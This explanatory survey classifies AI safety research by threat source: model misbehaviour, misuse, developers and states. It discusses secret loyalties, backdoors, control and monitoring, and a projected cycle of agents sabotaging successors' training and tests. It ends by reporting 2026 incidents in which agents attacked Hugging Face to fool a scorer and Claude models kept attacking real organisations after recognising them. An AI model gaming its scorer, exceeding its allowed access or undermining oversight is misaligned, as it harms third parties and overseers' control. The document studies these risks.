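# How AI safety research divides its attention among threats from models, users, developers and states

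## Four sources of harm and how to sort a paper among them

AI safety research studies how artificial intelligence systems could do serious harm and how to prevent it. Much of it concerns general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, which learn from huge collections of text and other data and increasingly act on computers with little supervision. A paper in the field normally relies on a threat model, an idea from computer security. This is a set of assumptions about who might cause harm, what they can do, what needs protection and whom the defender can trust, and many papers leave it implicit. Researchers trying to stop a chatbot from explaining how to make a nerve agent assume a hostile user and an honest company. Those trying to catch a model that deceives its testers assume that the testers mean well, and usually that their employer does too.

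AI safety papers fall into four groups, depending on whether the threat they address comes from the model, the user, the company that builds the model, or the government.

Model misbehaviour is harm caused by an AI system acting against the intentions of the people who built or use it. Researchers call a system misaligned when it pursues aims that these people did not intend. Alignment is the work of making a system act on intended goals or values, whoever chooses them, so a model that does what a swindler wants counts as aligned with the swindler.

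Misuse is harm that a person deliberately causes with an AI system. The person is usually a customer or a member of the public. Companies respond with safeguards, which are measures to stop a model from giving harmful help, such as training it to refuse and filtering its inputs and outputs.

A developer threat is harm that the company building an AI system, or people inside it, cause on purpose through their control of the system. One route is internal deployment, which is a company's own use of its systems, often before or without public release. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) warns that models used this way increase the damage a malicious insider can do. Another route is a secret loyalty, a hidden disposition that someone deliberately puts into a system so that it serves one person or group. *AI Integrity* (2026) contrasts a basic backdoor, which may need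 a fixed trigger, with a sophisticated secret loyalty, which would lead the model to make its own plans and adapt its behaviour to escape detection.

A state threat is harm that a government causes by deploying AI or dictating how it behaves. Developer and state threats both raise concerns about power concentration, in which a small group gains control over decisions that others used to share or check.

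Structural risk is harm from the interaction of many people, organisations or AI systems, with no single one at fault. *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) gives the example of the 2010 "flash crash", when trading algorithms from many firms interacted and wiped more than a trillion dollars off the US stock market within minutes.

### The state as thief and the state as commander

Governments appear in safety papers in two different roles, and a count that merges them will mislead. A foreign intelligence service may try to steal a model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine how the model behaves. Whoever holds the weights can remove the safety training and, as *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* points out, misuse the model on a large scale without any of the developer's safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026)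 likewise lists state-associated attackers alongside criminal groups that already use AI in cyberattacks. In both cases the company is the defender and the state is a well-funded outsider, so such work belongs with misuse.

A company's defences are not designed to stop a state that owns the system, buys it for its own police or can compel its maker. Critch and Russell expected tools against criminals to work also against states without strong AI laboratories of their own. For "more capable states" they proposed different measures, including AI mediators for peace treaties and technical ways of sharing control over powerful systems. Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues (2026) note in *Can Open Be Too Open?*, an ETH Zurich study of models whose makers publish everything, that the US government recently imposed temporary export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. Whether or not that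 order was harmful, it shows that a government can have authority over a developer that a thief does not.

### Google DeepMind's four areas

The large AI companies classify sources of harm differently. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, April 2025) sets out Google DeepMind's plan for preventing severe harm from artificial general intelligence. The plan concerns systems that match the top one per cent of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. It names four areas of risk and a driver for each.

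In misuse, the user is the adversary and instructs the system to cause harm against the developer's intent, as when a hacker uses it to attack critical infrastructure. In misalignment, the AI is the adversary and knowingly causes harm that the developer did not intend, for example by giving answers that survive human scrutiny although it "knows" them to be wrong. "Knowingly" here covers any reason for the harm that lies in the model or its training and that the designers would not endorse, including a bias the model could not put into words. Mistakes are harms that the system causes without knowing it, because the real world is complex. For example, an agent running a power grid might overload a line because it was unaware that the line needed maintenance. Structural risks come from interactions among many agents, driven by incentives and culture.

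The scheme is meant to group risks that call for similar remedies. Shah and colleagues' plan covers only two of the four areas, misuse and misalignment. They set mistakes aside because they think ordinary safety engineering makes severe harm from them much less likely. They also set aside structural risks, which they think need tailored solutions, often new norms or institutions, that a developer can hardly supply.

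The paper's scheme has no place for a malicious developer. Its definitions of misuse and misalignment both require the harm to go against the developer's intent, so neither covers harm that the developer wants. A model with a secret loyalty to its maker, for example, does exactly what its developer intended. Mistakes are excluded for the same reason. The paper describes structural risks as harms that no human or AI intends, which rules out a deliberate plot.

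A government fits the misuse category only sometimes. An agency that breaks the terms on which a company supplied a model is a misusing user. If the company approves of what the agency does, or obeys the agency, the condition about the developer's intent is again not met. Tyranny appears once in the list of structural risks, where the paper mentions unprecedented surveillance and "dictatorship lock-in". This placement is odd, since dictators generally intend their surveillance. The chapter on misuse also notes that automation may concentrate power in those who control AI systems, because a bad actor would need fewer human helpers. The paper therefore discusses the concern without giving it a category of its own.

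This is weaker evidence of an oversight than it may seem, because Shah and colleagues state that their areas are "neither mutually exclusive nor exhaustive", and a company's plan for defending its own models naturally treats the company as the defender. But when someone uses the four areas to classify a whole literature, papers on dishonest developers have to be put in a category that doesn't fit them or left out.

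### Other groupings

Bengio and colleagues, advised by experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations, sort risks into three groups. Malicious use includes criminal activity and AI-generated content, influence and manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical risks. Malfunctions include unreliability and loss of control. Systemic risks include effects on the labour market and on human autonomy. Their glossary defines malicious use as using something "to intentionally cause harm". This definition doesn't mention the developer's intentions, so it could include harm by a company or a government. Yet none of the eight topics is abuse by a developer, or by a government of its own people. The glossary defines tampering as secretly interfering with a system's development, and its example is hidden code that enables "unauthorised control". It is harder to call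 the control unauthorised when an owner hides such code in its own product.

The same glossary defines misalignment more carefully than most. It notes that the relevant intentions may be those of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole. Under that definition, a model secretly loyal to its developer is aligned with the developer but misaligned with the customer, so a coder could cite the glossary to classify it under misalignment.

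Other schemes move the boundary further. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists nation states and corporations among the actors who commit misuse. A survey using its categories would find plenty of work on misuse but could not show how much of it concerned companies. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a database of risks drawn from earlier publications, classifies risks by whether a human or an AI system causes them, whether on purpose, and whether before or after deployment. The first two categories do not distinguish between a fraudster, a chief executive and a minister who all mean harm. Only Critch and Russell (2023) give states a branch of their own. Their decision tree sorts harms by whether the creators of an AI form a unified group, whether they expected harm and whether they wanted it. It has separate types for wilful indifference (harm that creators allow as a side effect of, say, seeking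 profit), weaponisation by criminals and weaponisation by states.

### Three questions, and a ministry that loses its records

Three questions will place most papers. Who intends the harm? Whom do the researchers trust? Who suffers?

Intent is the main test for sorting a paper, but it also matters whom the paper trusts, because trust decides which defences make sense. Zingg and colleagues are unusually explicit about this. They distinguish a person who attacks a finished model through its inputs, an outsider who poisons public data or circulates a doctored copy of the model, a malicious insider, and a malicious developer. They trust the developer when they discuss the outsiders and the insider, but not in the last case. Filters and monitoring run on the company's own machines, so they can restrain users but can't protect users whom the company is deceiving. A customer of a closed model can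 only check it from outside, such as by trying out prompts, looking for signs that the company has swapped the model, or rerunning published tests.

Asking who is harmed separates cases that otherwise look alike. A flaw in ordinary software mostly endangers the person running it, who therefore has a reason to install the fix. A jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model past its refusals, can endanger people who never used the model, and as Zingg and colleagues observe, the attacker has no reason to install a fix. The victim of a secret loyalty is often the customer, while the victim of a state threat may be a citizen who cannot switch to another provider.

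Suppose a ministry buys an AI agent to manage its archive of contracts and later finds several thousand records missing. The system's log would show the same deletion under each of the following explanations.

Perhaps the agent was told to remove duplicates and mistook amended contracts for copies. Perhaps an official who had taken bribes told it, falsely, that a court had ordered the files destroyed. Perhaps the vendor had trained the agent to protect the vendor, and the contracts recorded years of overcharging. Or perhaps the minister ordered the deletion a week before a parliamentary inquiry, and the agent complied.

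| Why the records disappeared | Who intends the harm | Who remains trustworthy | Who suffers | Source of harm | Area under Shah and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent erred | Nobody | Ministry, staff, vendor | Ministry and public | Model misbehaviour | Mistake |
| An official tricked it | The official | Ministry, vendor | Ministry and public | Misuse | Misuse |
| The vendor built in a secret loyalty | The vendor | Ministry and staff | The ministry, as customer | Developer threat | None |
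| The minister ordered it | The minister | Possibly the vendor | The inquiry and the public | State threat | Misuse if the vendor forbids such use, otherwise none |

Small changes to the story affect where it belongs in the table. If the agent had known that the staff wanted the files, and had deleted them because a smaller archive improved its performance score, Shah and colleagues would call it misalignment, though it would still be model misbehaviour. The minister and the corrupt official are both users in the technical sense, but the minister's order has the authority of the state behind it, which leaves the staff and the agent with nobody above them to appeal to.

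The secret loyalty is the hardest to classify. If a single engineer planted it without the vendor's knowledge, Zingg and colleagues would call the engineer a malicious insider and still trust the company, while the definition of a developer threat given above covers both the engineer and the company. If a foreign service planted it through web pages that the vendor later collected as training data, the vendor is a victim and the state is an outsider. The ministry may never find out which of these happened. Even someone who discovers a backdoor, the paper notes, can hardly prove that the developer put it there, since another party may have poisoned the data first.

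### One method, several categories

Research papers are often about methods, and a method can easily apply to more than one source of harm. Zingg and colleagues, for example, match model poisoning to three of their four adversaries: the outside poisoner, the insider and the developer. A better detector for poisoned models therefore contributes to work on all three.

The Google DeepMind plan has the same overlap between users and models. Red teaming means attacking one's own system to find its weak points. To test defences against misuse, the red team plays a hostile customer. In what Shah and colleagues call a control evaluation, it prompts or retrains the model to attempt harm and watches how far the model gets. Developers can also monitor for suspicious users or for suspicious behaviour by the model. Some methods are dual use, meaning they can serve harmful ends as well as beneficial ones.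 Shah and colleagues mention that better alignment techniques would let governments require models to follow a chosen specification, and the same techniques would presumably make a model follow the minister's specification too.

Any count of the literature has to decide how to classify papers that leave the source of harm unclear. *The AI risk repository* coded 1,480 of 1,725 risks (86 per cent) by cause; the other 245 did not contain enough information. Papers can be harder to sort than these entries, which at least described risks. A paper on a detection method may say only that it guards against "an attacker".

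Suppose that a collection of 100 safety papers includes ten of that sort, all on detecting backdoors, and no others that bear on dishonest companies. A coder who gives each paper one label and reads "attacker" as an outsider will find that none of the papers address developers as a threat, while a coder who allows several labels will find that ten per cent do. Both have followed their own rules correctly, so any claim about neglectedness, which is how little effort a problem receives compared with its importance, depends on the coding rules. Coding only the adversary that the researchers name is stricter and probably better, since a determined reader can connect almost any security method to almost any adversary. But it will undercount work on developers wherever researchers write only "attacker".

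## How published safety papers divide among the four threats

Most safety papers at the big machine-learning conferences concern models that misbehave or users who misuse them. Nobody seems to have counted how many concern threats from developers or governments, because existing classifications have no category for them.

The most useful classification dates from 2026 and covers the leading machine learning conferences, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. It includes all 55,794 papers they accepted from 2019 up to ICML 2026, but not those from NeurIPS 2026, which meets later in the year. A language model used each paper's title and abstract to sort it into one of four classes, which were AI safety; truthfulness, reliability and explanation; ethics and fairness; and general capabilities. It put 2,328 papers, or 4.2 per cent, under AI safety. That share grew from 0.3 per cent (nine papers) in 2019 to 8.3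 per cent (999 papers) in 2026. Nine in ten of the safety papers date from 2024 or later, so the totals mainly describe recent work.

The model then gave each safety paper one of 17 subdomains.

| Subdomain | What the papers are about | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | How a model works internally | 657 | 28.2% |
| Alignment training | Training models to behave as intended | 457 | 19.6% |
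| Adversarial robustness | Withstanding inputs designed to make a model fail | 298 | 12.8% |
| Red-teaming | Attacking models to find their weak points | 286 | 12.3% |
| Safeguards | Refusals, filters and other barriers to harmful help | 199 | 8.5% |
| Scalable oversight | Supervising models whose work people cannot easily check | 164 | 7.0% |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | Whether a model is able to do serious harm | 55 | 2.4% |
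| Monitoring | Watching a model in use for signs of trouble | 53 | 2.3% |
| Multi-agent safety | Risks when AI systems interact | 45 | 1.9% |
| Scheming and deception | Models that hide their aims or mislead people | 34 | 1.5% |
| Agent foundations | The mathematical theory of goal-directed systems | 27 | 1.2% |
| Policy and governance | Rules and institutions for AI | 26 | 1.1% |
| Control | Limiting the damage a model could do if it were misaligned | 9 | 0.4% |
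| Strategy and forecasting | Where AI is heading and how to prepare | 8 | 0.3% |
| Model organisms | Models that researchers train to misbehave in order to study them | 5 | 0.2% |
| Biorisk | AI help with biological weapons | 3 | 0.1% |
| AI welfare | Whether AI systems have interests that matter morally | 2 | 0.1% |

### Sorting the subjects by who causes the harm

A subject heading doesn't specify who is supposed to cause the harm, so the grouping below is editorial and not part of the original classification. The last column gives the shares with interpretability excluded.

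| Assumed source of harm | Subdomains | Papers | Share | Without interpretability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model misbehaviour | Interpretability, alignment training, scalable oversight, monitoring, scheming and deception, control, model organisms | 1,379 | 59% | 43% |
| Malicious users | Adversarial robustness, red-teaming, safeguards, biorisk | 786 | 34% | 47% |
| Unclear | Dangerous-capability evaluations, multi-agent safety, agent foundations, AI welfare | 129 | 6% | 8% |
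| Policy and strategy | Policy and governance, strategy and forecasting | 34 | 1.5% | 2% |

Some papers are easy to place. A paper on scheming is about the threat from models, and a paper on filtering out requests for bomb-making instructions is about the threat from users. Dangerous-capability evaluations, such as tests of whether a model can write malware, are harder to place because the model could write the malware at a criminal's request or unprompted.

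Interpretability is the largest subject, and its placement is the most doubtful. It is counted here under model misbehaviour because safety researchers often hope to use it to catch a model whose real reasons differ from its stated ones. But many interpretability papers only try to explain how a network represents language or images, and don't address any of the four threats. Without them, model misbehaviour falls behind malicious users, with 722 of the remaining 1,671 papers compared with 786.

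Alignment training is similarly hard to classify, since teaching a model to refuse a poisoner's questions is also a defence against the poisoner. Interpretability and alignment training together contain 1,114 papers. If 297 of those, a little over a quarter, belong with malicious users, the order reverses again. Any claim that more safety research addresses misalignment than misuse, or the opposite, therefore depends on how these two subjects are coded. Policy and strategy stay at about 2 per cent either way.

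The 59 per cent figure also overstates how much of this work deals with a model that turns against its makers. The subjects that address this possibility most directly (scheming and deception, control, and model organisms) have 48 papers between them, or 2 per cent of the total.

### Where papers on developers and governments would end up

None of the 17 subdomains is for harm by developers or states, so the classifier had to put any papers on these threats elsewhere.

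If researchers gave a model a secret loyalty to its maker and then asked auditors to find it, the classifier would probably file their paper under model organisms or interpretability, and the regrouping above would count it as work on model misbehaviour. A paper on backdoors that a dishonest company might plant would probably go under adversarial robustness, so the regrouping would count it with work on malicious users. A study of police face recognition might not reach the subdomains, because the classifier could send it to ethics and fairness at the start.

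The 34 papers on policy and strategy are a poor proxy for the missing categories. A paper proposing that governments license AI developers may address the threat from developers, but it relies on the government rather than treating it as a threat, and a forecast of AI progress need not address any of the four threats. The technical papers on backdoors and audits are counted elsewhere in the table. So the 1.5 per cent is neither an upper nor a lower limit on the attention that developers and states receive.

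The list of subdomains has a category for AI welfare, which contains only two papers, but no category for abuse by developers. People who draw up such lists include the subjects their field already recognises, and harm by developers and governments seems not to have been among them. The omission is a small piece of evidence about how researchers describe their field, but it is little guide to how many papers they have written on the subject.

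### A second classification gives similar shares

*Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) used a similar method for a different purpose, to find out how research on AI safety and AI ethics treats harm to Black people. The study covers 69,290 papers from the main tracks of ten conferences between 2020 and 2025, including NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR and conferences on language processing and on AI ethics. A language model screened all the papers, and those that remained were then confirmed and coded with a longer set of instructions, which left 2,182 safety papers.

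Silva uses nearly the same safety subdomains as those above, but adds harm and trustworthiness evaluations (91 papers) and auditing and third-party evaluation (13 papers). If both are counted as "unclear", the same regrouping puts 60 per cent of papers under model misbehaviour, 31 per cent under malicious users, 8 per cent under unclear and 1.2 per cent under policy and strategy. Excluding interpretability lowers model misbehaviour to 39 per cent and raises malicious users to 47 per cent, which again puts malicious users first.

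The match between the two classifications is less impressive than it looks because they share three conferences and most of their categories, and both used models from the DeepSeek family. Their agreement shows that the method gives stable results, but a mistake in the shared categories would appear in both.

The two classifications agree less on individual subjects than on the groups. Silva has 127 papers on adversarial robustness and 422 on red-teaming, while the three-conference data has 298 and 286. Part of the difference must come from the different years and venues, but the two subjects are also hard to tell apart, since a paper that attacks a chatbot could go under either. Together they total 549 papers in Silva and 584 in the three-conference data. Both belong with malicious users, so confusing them hardly affects the regrouping.

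Silva also tested the labels by having a second language model, from a different family, recode samples of the papers. The two models agreed in 98 per cent of cases on whether a paper belonged in safety or ethics, and in 85 per cent on its broad group of subdomains. They agreed less on whether safety or ethics was a real aim of the paper or only a side note, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.46, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The figure is low partly because the models judged it a real aim of most papers, and kappa tends to fall when one answer dominates. One author then labelled the papers on which the models disagreed. As Silva acknowledges, this misses papers that both models mislabelled in the same way. A paper on dishonest developers would probably be among them, since neither model had a suitable label for it.

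Thirteen of Silva's safety papers, or 0.6 per cent, cover auditing and third-party evaluation. They are relevant to threats from developers because an outside auditor has a reason not to take the company's word. But many audits look for flaws that an honest company would want to know about, so fewer than 13 of the papers may deal with the company as a threat.

Silva's data includes papers on government conduct, but classifies them under ethics. Of the 4,226 ethics papers, 27 are mainly about surveillance and policing and 25 are mainly about AI in the public sector. Counting these 52 as safety research would raise the number of papers on states, but not by much, and some of them surely concern well-meant uses of AI by public bodies.

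### How the definition of safety changes the count

Silva defined safety narrowly, as work on highly capable systems and the risks of misalignment, misuse, loss of control and catastrophe. Work on the robustness of ordinary image classifiers counted as reliability. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg, 2025), which found that over 80 per cent of collaborations stay within either safety or ethics, used a broader definition. Silva compared the two sets of labels on papers included in both studies. Of 1,882 papers that the broader definition treated as safety, Silva's screening put 27 per cent in safety, 31 per cent in reliability, 32 per cent in general machine learning and the rest in ethics.

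Definitions also affect how fast the field appears to grow. For *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) ran a keyword search on the titles and abstracts of papers at NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR and a group of language-processing conferences. They found about 600 AI safety papers in 2022, or 9 per cent of the total, and more than 2,000 in 2025, about 12 per cent. The three-conference classification has 48 safety papers in 2022, or 1.0 per cent, and 744 in 2025, or 6.1 per cent. Over those three years, the share of safety research grew by about a third on the keyword count and sixfold on the classification.

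The keyword count also ranks the subjects differently. Chalkidis and Søgaard divided safety by type of harm because they wanted to show that researchers overlook harms to people's minds, such as addiction to chatbots and the loss of skills through relying on them. Information hazards (mainly false statements) and discrimination and hate speech received the most attention. Malicious actors came a distant third, followed by violent, sexual or illegal content. Harms to cognition and mental health came last, with 10 papers out of roughly 18,000 in 2025.

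Malicious actors rank lower here largely because the other classifications mostly count the higher-ranked subjects as reliability or ethics. The category is also narrower, since it mainly covers cyberattacks, child abuse material and weapons of mass destruction. A paper about a user who coaxes a chatbot into writing violent threats might fall under harmful content instead. This ranking measures something different from the regrouping above, so it doesn't really conflict with it. It too has no category for dishonest developers.

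The definitional problem was already present in Toner and Acharya's 2022 study, *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*. They worked at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which had grouped the world's scientific papers into clusters according to which papers cite one another. They selected eight clusters on robustness, interpretability and reward learning, where a system learns from people what its goal should be. These contained 15,197 papers: 6,154 in the clusters on robustness, 5,004 in those on interpretability and 4,039 in those on reward learning. The numbers are much larger than the conference counts because the map covers far more of the literature, including robotics, and because every cluster contains some papers unrelated to safety.

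The largest cluster, with 4,406 papers, dealt almost exclusively with adversarial examples. These are inputs designed to make a system fail, such as a photograph with slightly altered pixels that makes an image classifier label a school bus an ostrich. Safety research therefore often dealt with hostile outsiders well before ChatGPT. But Toner and Acharya chose the three areas before counting the papers, so the areas' relative sizes don't measure how the whole field divided its attention.

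Toner and Acharya defined AI safety as mainly technical research on unintended AI behaviour, as opposed to legal, political or social research. Like Google DeepMind's scheme, that definition leaves out harm that a company intends. They also found a ninth cluster of 1,268 papers on AI risk and the future of AI, many of them philosophical, but described it in an appendix because it was not mainly technical. Papers on the political dangers of AI would more likely have been in that cluster than in the other eight.

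The two recent classifications differ even on the state of the field at that time. In the three-conference data, adversarial robustness was the largest subject from 2020 to 2022, and interpretability overtook it in 2023. In Silva's data, work on understanding models already made up 56 per cent of safety papers in 2020 and fell to 33 per cent by 2025. The most likely reason for the difference is Silva's rule about image classifiers, which excludes much of the early robustness research from safety. One classification also has only 26 safety papers from 2020 and the other only 34, so neither trend is strong evidence.

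### What companies and leading universities publish

A large part of AI safety work appears in preprints, workshop papers, company reports and posts on research forums, which the three-conference data and Silva's leave out. A subject could look neglected at conferences only because its researchers publish elsewhere. This may be true of control, which has nine papers in the three-conference data.

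Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) wrote *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. They collected 80 safety papers by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI from January 2022 to July 2024, searching the companies' websites by hand and a preprint server by keyword. They sorted the papers into eleven categories, two of which were empty. The largest was better use of human feedback in training, with 31 papers, followed by interpretability with 19, robustness with 10 and safety evaluations with 9. They found no papers on control, though the search ended more than two years ago.

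A similar regrouping puts 59 of the 80 papers, or 74 per cent, under model misbehaviour. If robustness counts as a defence against users, that threat has 12 papers, or 15 per cent. The threat addressed by the 9 evaluation papers is unclear. This time the order stays the same without the interpretability papers, with model misbehaviour accounting for 40 of the remaining 61. The companies' published research therefore focused more heavily on model misbehaviour than the conference papers did, although the sample is small and model misbehaviour's lead depends on how one interprets the 31 papers on human feedback.

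The low figure for users may be an undercount because, as Delaney and colleagues point out, companies may withhold some research on adversarial attacks. Publishing it could help attackers, whereas publishing interpretability research is fairly safe. The study's scope also determines the results for developers and states. It covered technical work that makes large-scale accidents or misuse less likely, but excluded technical tools for AI governance. A company is unlikely to publish research on protecting the public from that company, but this search could have missed such a paper.

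*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) included universities and a wider range of subjects. It compared research from January 2020 to March 2025 at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities (Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Washington). After a keyword search, a language model picked out 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, 795 from the universities and 383 from the companies.

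According to the abstract, the 1,178 safety papers came from 9,439 papers on generative AI, but the two entries for "All Generative AI" in the main table add up to only 8,261. The difference is exactly 1,178, so those entries evidently leave out the safety papers, and 9,439 is the full total. When each institution gets credit only for its share of a paper's authors, safety and reliability account for 12 per cent of the universities' generative AI papers and 16 per cent of the companies'.

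The model sorted the safety papers into eight subcategories:

- testing and evaluation
- alignment before deployment
- risks after deployment and model traits
- ethics and bias
- safety of AI agents
- interpretability and transparency
- policy and governance
- privacy and security

The companies concentrated on alignment and on testing and evaluation. They consistently gave low priority to policy and governance, and to risks after deployment. Ethics and bias had become subjects studied mainly at universities.

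Strauss and colleagues were most concerned about what happens once a product is on the market. A separate keyword search of all the generative AI papers found that only 6 per cent of university papers and 4 per cent of company papers touched on a list of high-risk uses and problems. These are the adjusted numbers for some of them:

| Subject | University papers | Company papers |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 53 | 9 |
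| Misinformation | 53 | 8 |
| Finance | 36 | 9 |
| False or inaccurate output | 28 | 24 |
| Persuasion, flattery and other effects on behaviour | 16 | 6 |
| Disclosure, auditing and standards | 15 | 7 |
| Copyright | 3 | 2 |

None of the papers on effects on behaviour dealt with addiction or with users who form relationships with chatbots. Only four papers in the database examined moderation and filtering in practice, which is surprising given how much companies rely on both to stop misuse. However, the keyword lists are crude. A paper on phishing counts as misinformation, while a paper that describes the same problem in other words isn't counted.

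The eight subcategories come closer than the other schemes to including developers as a possible source of harm. The definition of risks after deployment mentions companies that design their products to pursue profit, for instance by making them addictive, but the same category includes criminals who use models for ransomware. The privacy and security category likewise combines attacks by outsiders, theft of a model's weights and "misuse in surveillance". Even with the full data, someone would have to go back to the papers to work out the share for developers or states.

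Strauss and colleagues also found that the companies' generative AI papers averaged 78 citations, compared with 22 for the universities' papers. If citations measure attention, counting papers understates the attention given to alignment and evaluation, the subjects that companies prefer.

### What a proper count would need

No published count appears to classify safety papers by the adversary they assume. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) is the closest in method. It covers 1,780 safety papers, including preprints from 35 laboratories and individual researchers, and 1,775 ethics papers from two conferences. One of its two authors labelled every paper by hand from its title and abstract, assigning up to three categories, with the papers in random order and the categories shuffled. This avoids two weaknesses of the conference classifications, which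 omit preprints and give each paper one main subject. But the categories describe risks and remedies, so when several kinds of actor could cause a risk, the label would not show which one the paper assumes. And because only one person labelled the papers, there is no way to tell how often someone else would have chosen differently.

A count designed for the purpose would start with the same mix of sources: conference papers, preprints, company reports and forum posts. It would merge duplicates and report each source separately. It should also keep papers that a narrow definition of safety would class as ethics or reliability, at least until someone has recorded which adversary each one addresses. Readers could then see the results under both a narrow and a broad definition.

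The coders would have to read more than abstracts. Silva found that 37 per cent of safety abstracts mention no harm, let alone who causes it, and researchers usually set out a threat model in the body of a paper. Reading the full papers is practical because the team behind the three-conference classification has already retrieved the full text of about 2,300 of the safety papers it classified, to identify employers and funders.

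For each paper, the coders would answer the three questions about intent, trust and victims, with separate codes for the state as thief and the state as commander. They should be able to name several adversaries and mark one as the main one, and they must be allowed to answer "not stated". They also need to record separately whether the researchers name an adversary and whether their method would work against one.

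The share of papers in a rare category is hard to estimate. If one safety paper in a hundred treated the developer as the threat, there would be about 23 among 2,328 papers. A classifier that found all of them but also wrongly applied the label to 2 per cent of the other papers would add about 46 false cases, so the reported share would be three times the true one. Labelling a random sample by hand is not much better. A sample of 200 papers would contain about two on developers, and estimating the share to within half a percentage point would take roughly 1,500.

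It would be sensible to combine the two methods. A language model would flag every paper that might concern a developer or a state, including doubtful cases, and two people would independently read all the flagged papers. They would also read a random sample of the rest to estimate how many the model had missed. The sample should include extra papers on backdoors, auditing, interpretability and model organisms, where unlabelled work on dishonest developers is most likely to be. If the readers still found that only one or two papers in a hundred concerned developers or states, the labels would be unlikely to explain the gap.

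## The case for concentrating on models that misbehave

Some people think model misbehaviour deserves most of the attention, because we may be unable to correct a very capable AI system once it has aims that nobody intended. They argue that every other use of AI, good or bad, depends on somebody being able to steer the system. In their view, steering is a technical problem, so people with technical skills should work on it, and the companies that build the systems can start at once, without waiting for new laws or institutions.

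Stuart Russell, the Berkeley computer scientist who co-wrote *TASRA*, put the underlying worry as a question in November 2026: "How do we retain power forever over entities far more powerful than ourselves?" (Hindustan Times, *‘Significant loss of control’*).

### Why correction might come too late

Engineers usually fix software after it fails, but Shah and colleagues think developers cannot wait to see harm on the scale of humanity before deciding how to prevent it. They also expect supervision to become harder as systems grow more capable than their supervisors, and find it plausible that very powerful systems will exist by 2030.

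In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues describe how misalignment could become permanent. They work at Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI systems. AI companies increasingly build their next models using agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. A misaligned agent doing this work could tamper with its successor's training to make it misaligned too, then sabotage the tests that would have revealed the problem. The company would give the more capable successor the same job, and the process would repeat.

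Some of the conditions for models to misbehave undetected already exist. According to Pistillo and colleagues, Anthropic's Claude models led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Automated monitors at Anthropic flag roughly 100,000 records of AI activity a week, and staff read about 50 of them. Standard alignment tests recently failed to distinguish ordinary models from models that researchers had trained to be misaligned. Bengio and colleagues found that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence than it used to be.

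The cycle itself remains a projection. Pistillo and colleagues acknowledge that people at these companies still set the broad direction of research and approve major decisions such as releases.

Misalignment isn't the only threat that could cause irreversible harm. A government could also use AI to make itself impossible to remove. The prospect of permanent harm is therefore a reason to work early on several threats. It favours a focus on misalignment only if misalignment is more likely, will arrive sooner or would defeat efforts against the others. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10 per cent, according to Hindustan Times. That is a personal judgement, and it doesn't separate misalignment from other causes, so it can't settle how the threats compare.

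### Steering, skills and the power to act

A hospital that wants an AI system to plan treatments and a ministry that wants one to track dissidents both need a system that follows instructions. Who chooses a system's aim hardly matters if nobody can make the system pursue it. Shah and colleagues noted that rules about how models should behave also depend on being able to steer them.

But models can be steered to varying degrees. Today's models follow instructions well enough for fraud and surveillance, even if they sometimes fail, so a police force can use them before anyone solves alignment. The claim that everything else depends on steering is more convincing for future systems that run whole organisations with little human help.

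The claim that the problem is technical depends on there being work for engineers to do. Shah and colleagues propose work that suits people who already know how to train and test models. Developers would improve their oversight of models, partly by using AI to help judge work that people cannot easily check. They would train the model on the resulting feedback and look for situations in which good behaviour might not carry over from training. In case the training fails anyway, they would treat the model as an untrusted insider, restricting its access and monitoring what it does.

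However, even people who worry a great deal about misalignment don't expect technical researchers to solve it alone. Shah and colleagues call technical work "only half of the picture" and also want effective governance and agreed standards, because competition could push companies to neglect safety. Pistillo and colleagues want a government-backed standard for reporting how much work companies have handed to AI agents.

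A company can change its own models directly, whereas structural risks often require new norms or institutions. That is a good reason for the company to work on its own models, but a weaker one for anyone else to do so. A university researcher can't change how OpenAI trains its models, but can build a test for backdoors or study how police use face recognition.

### What AI agents did in 2026

Pistillo and colleagues say the first real-world incidents of "bounded" loss of control, which people can contain, though perhaps with great difficulty, happened in 2026. The largest began in July, when OpenAI was testing how well its agents could exploit software flaws. The agents were supposed to work in isolation.

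OpenAI let two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research investigate on its premises. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unauthorised channel. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They seem to have done this mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, so that they could fool it. Agents joined the attack even though they recognised that it was outside their assigned tasks.

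Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. The models were supposed to attack fictional targets, and their instructions said that they had no internet access. This was wrong, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and an outside testing company. The models responded differently to signs that their targets were real:

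| Claude model | Runs | Did it recognise that the target was real? | What it did next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 4 | Yes, in every run | Continued |
| Mythos 5 | 1 | It suspected so, then decided that it was in a simulation | Continued |
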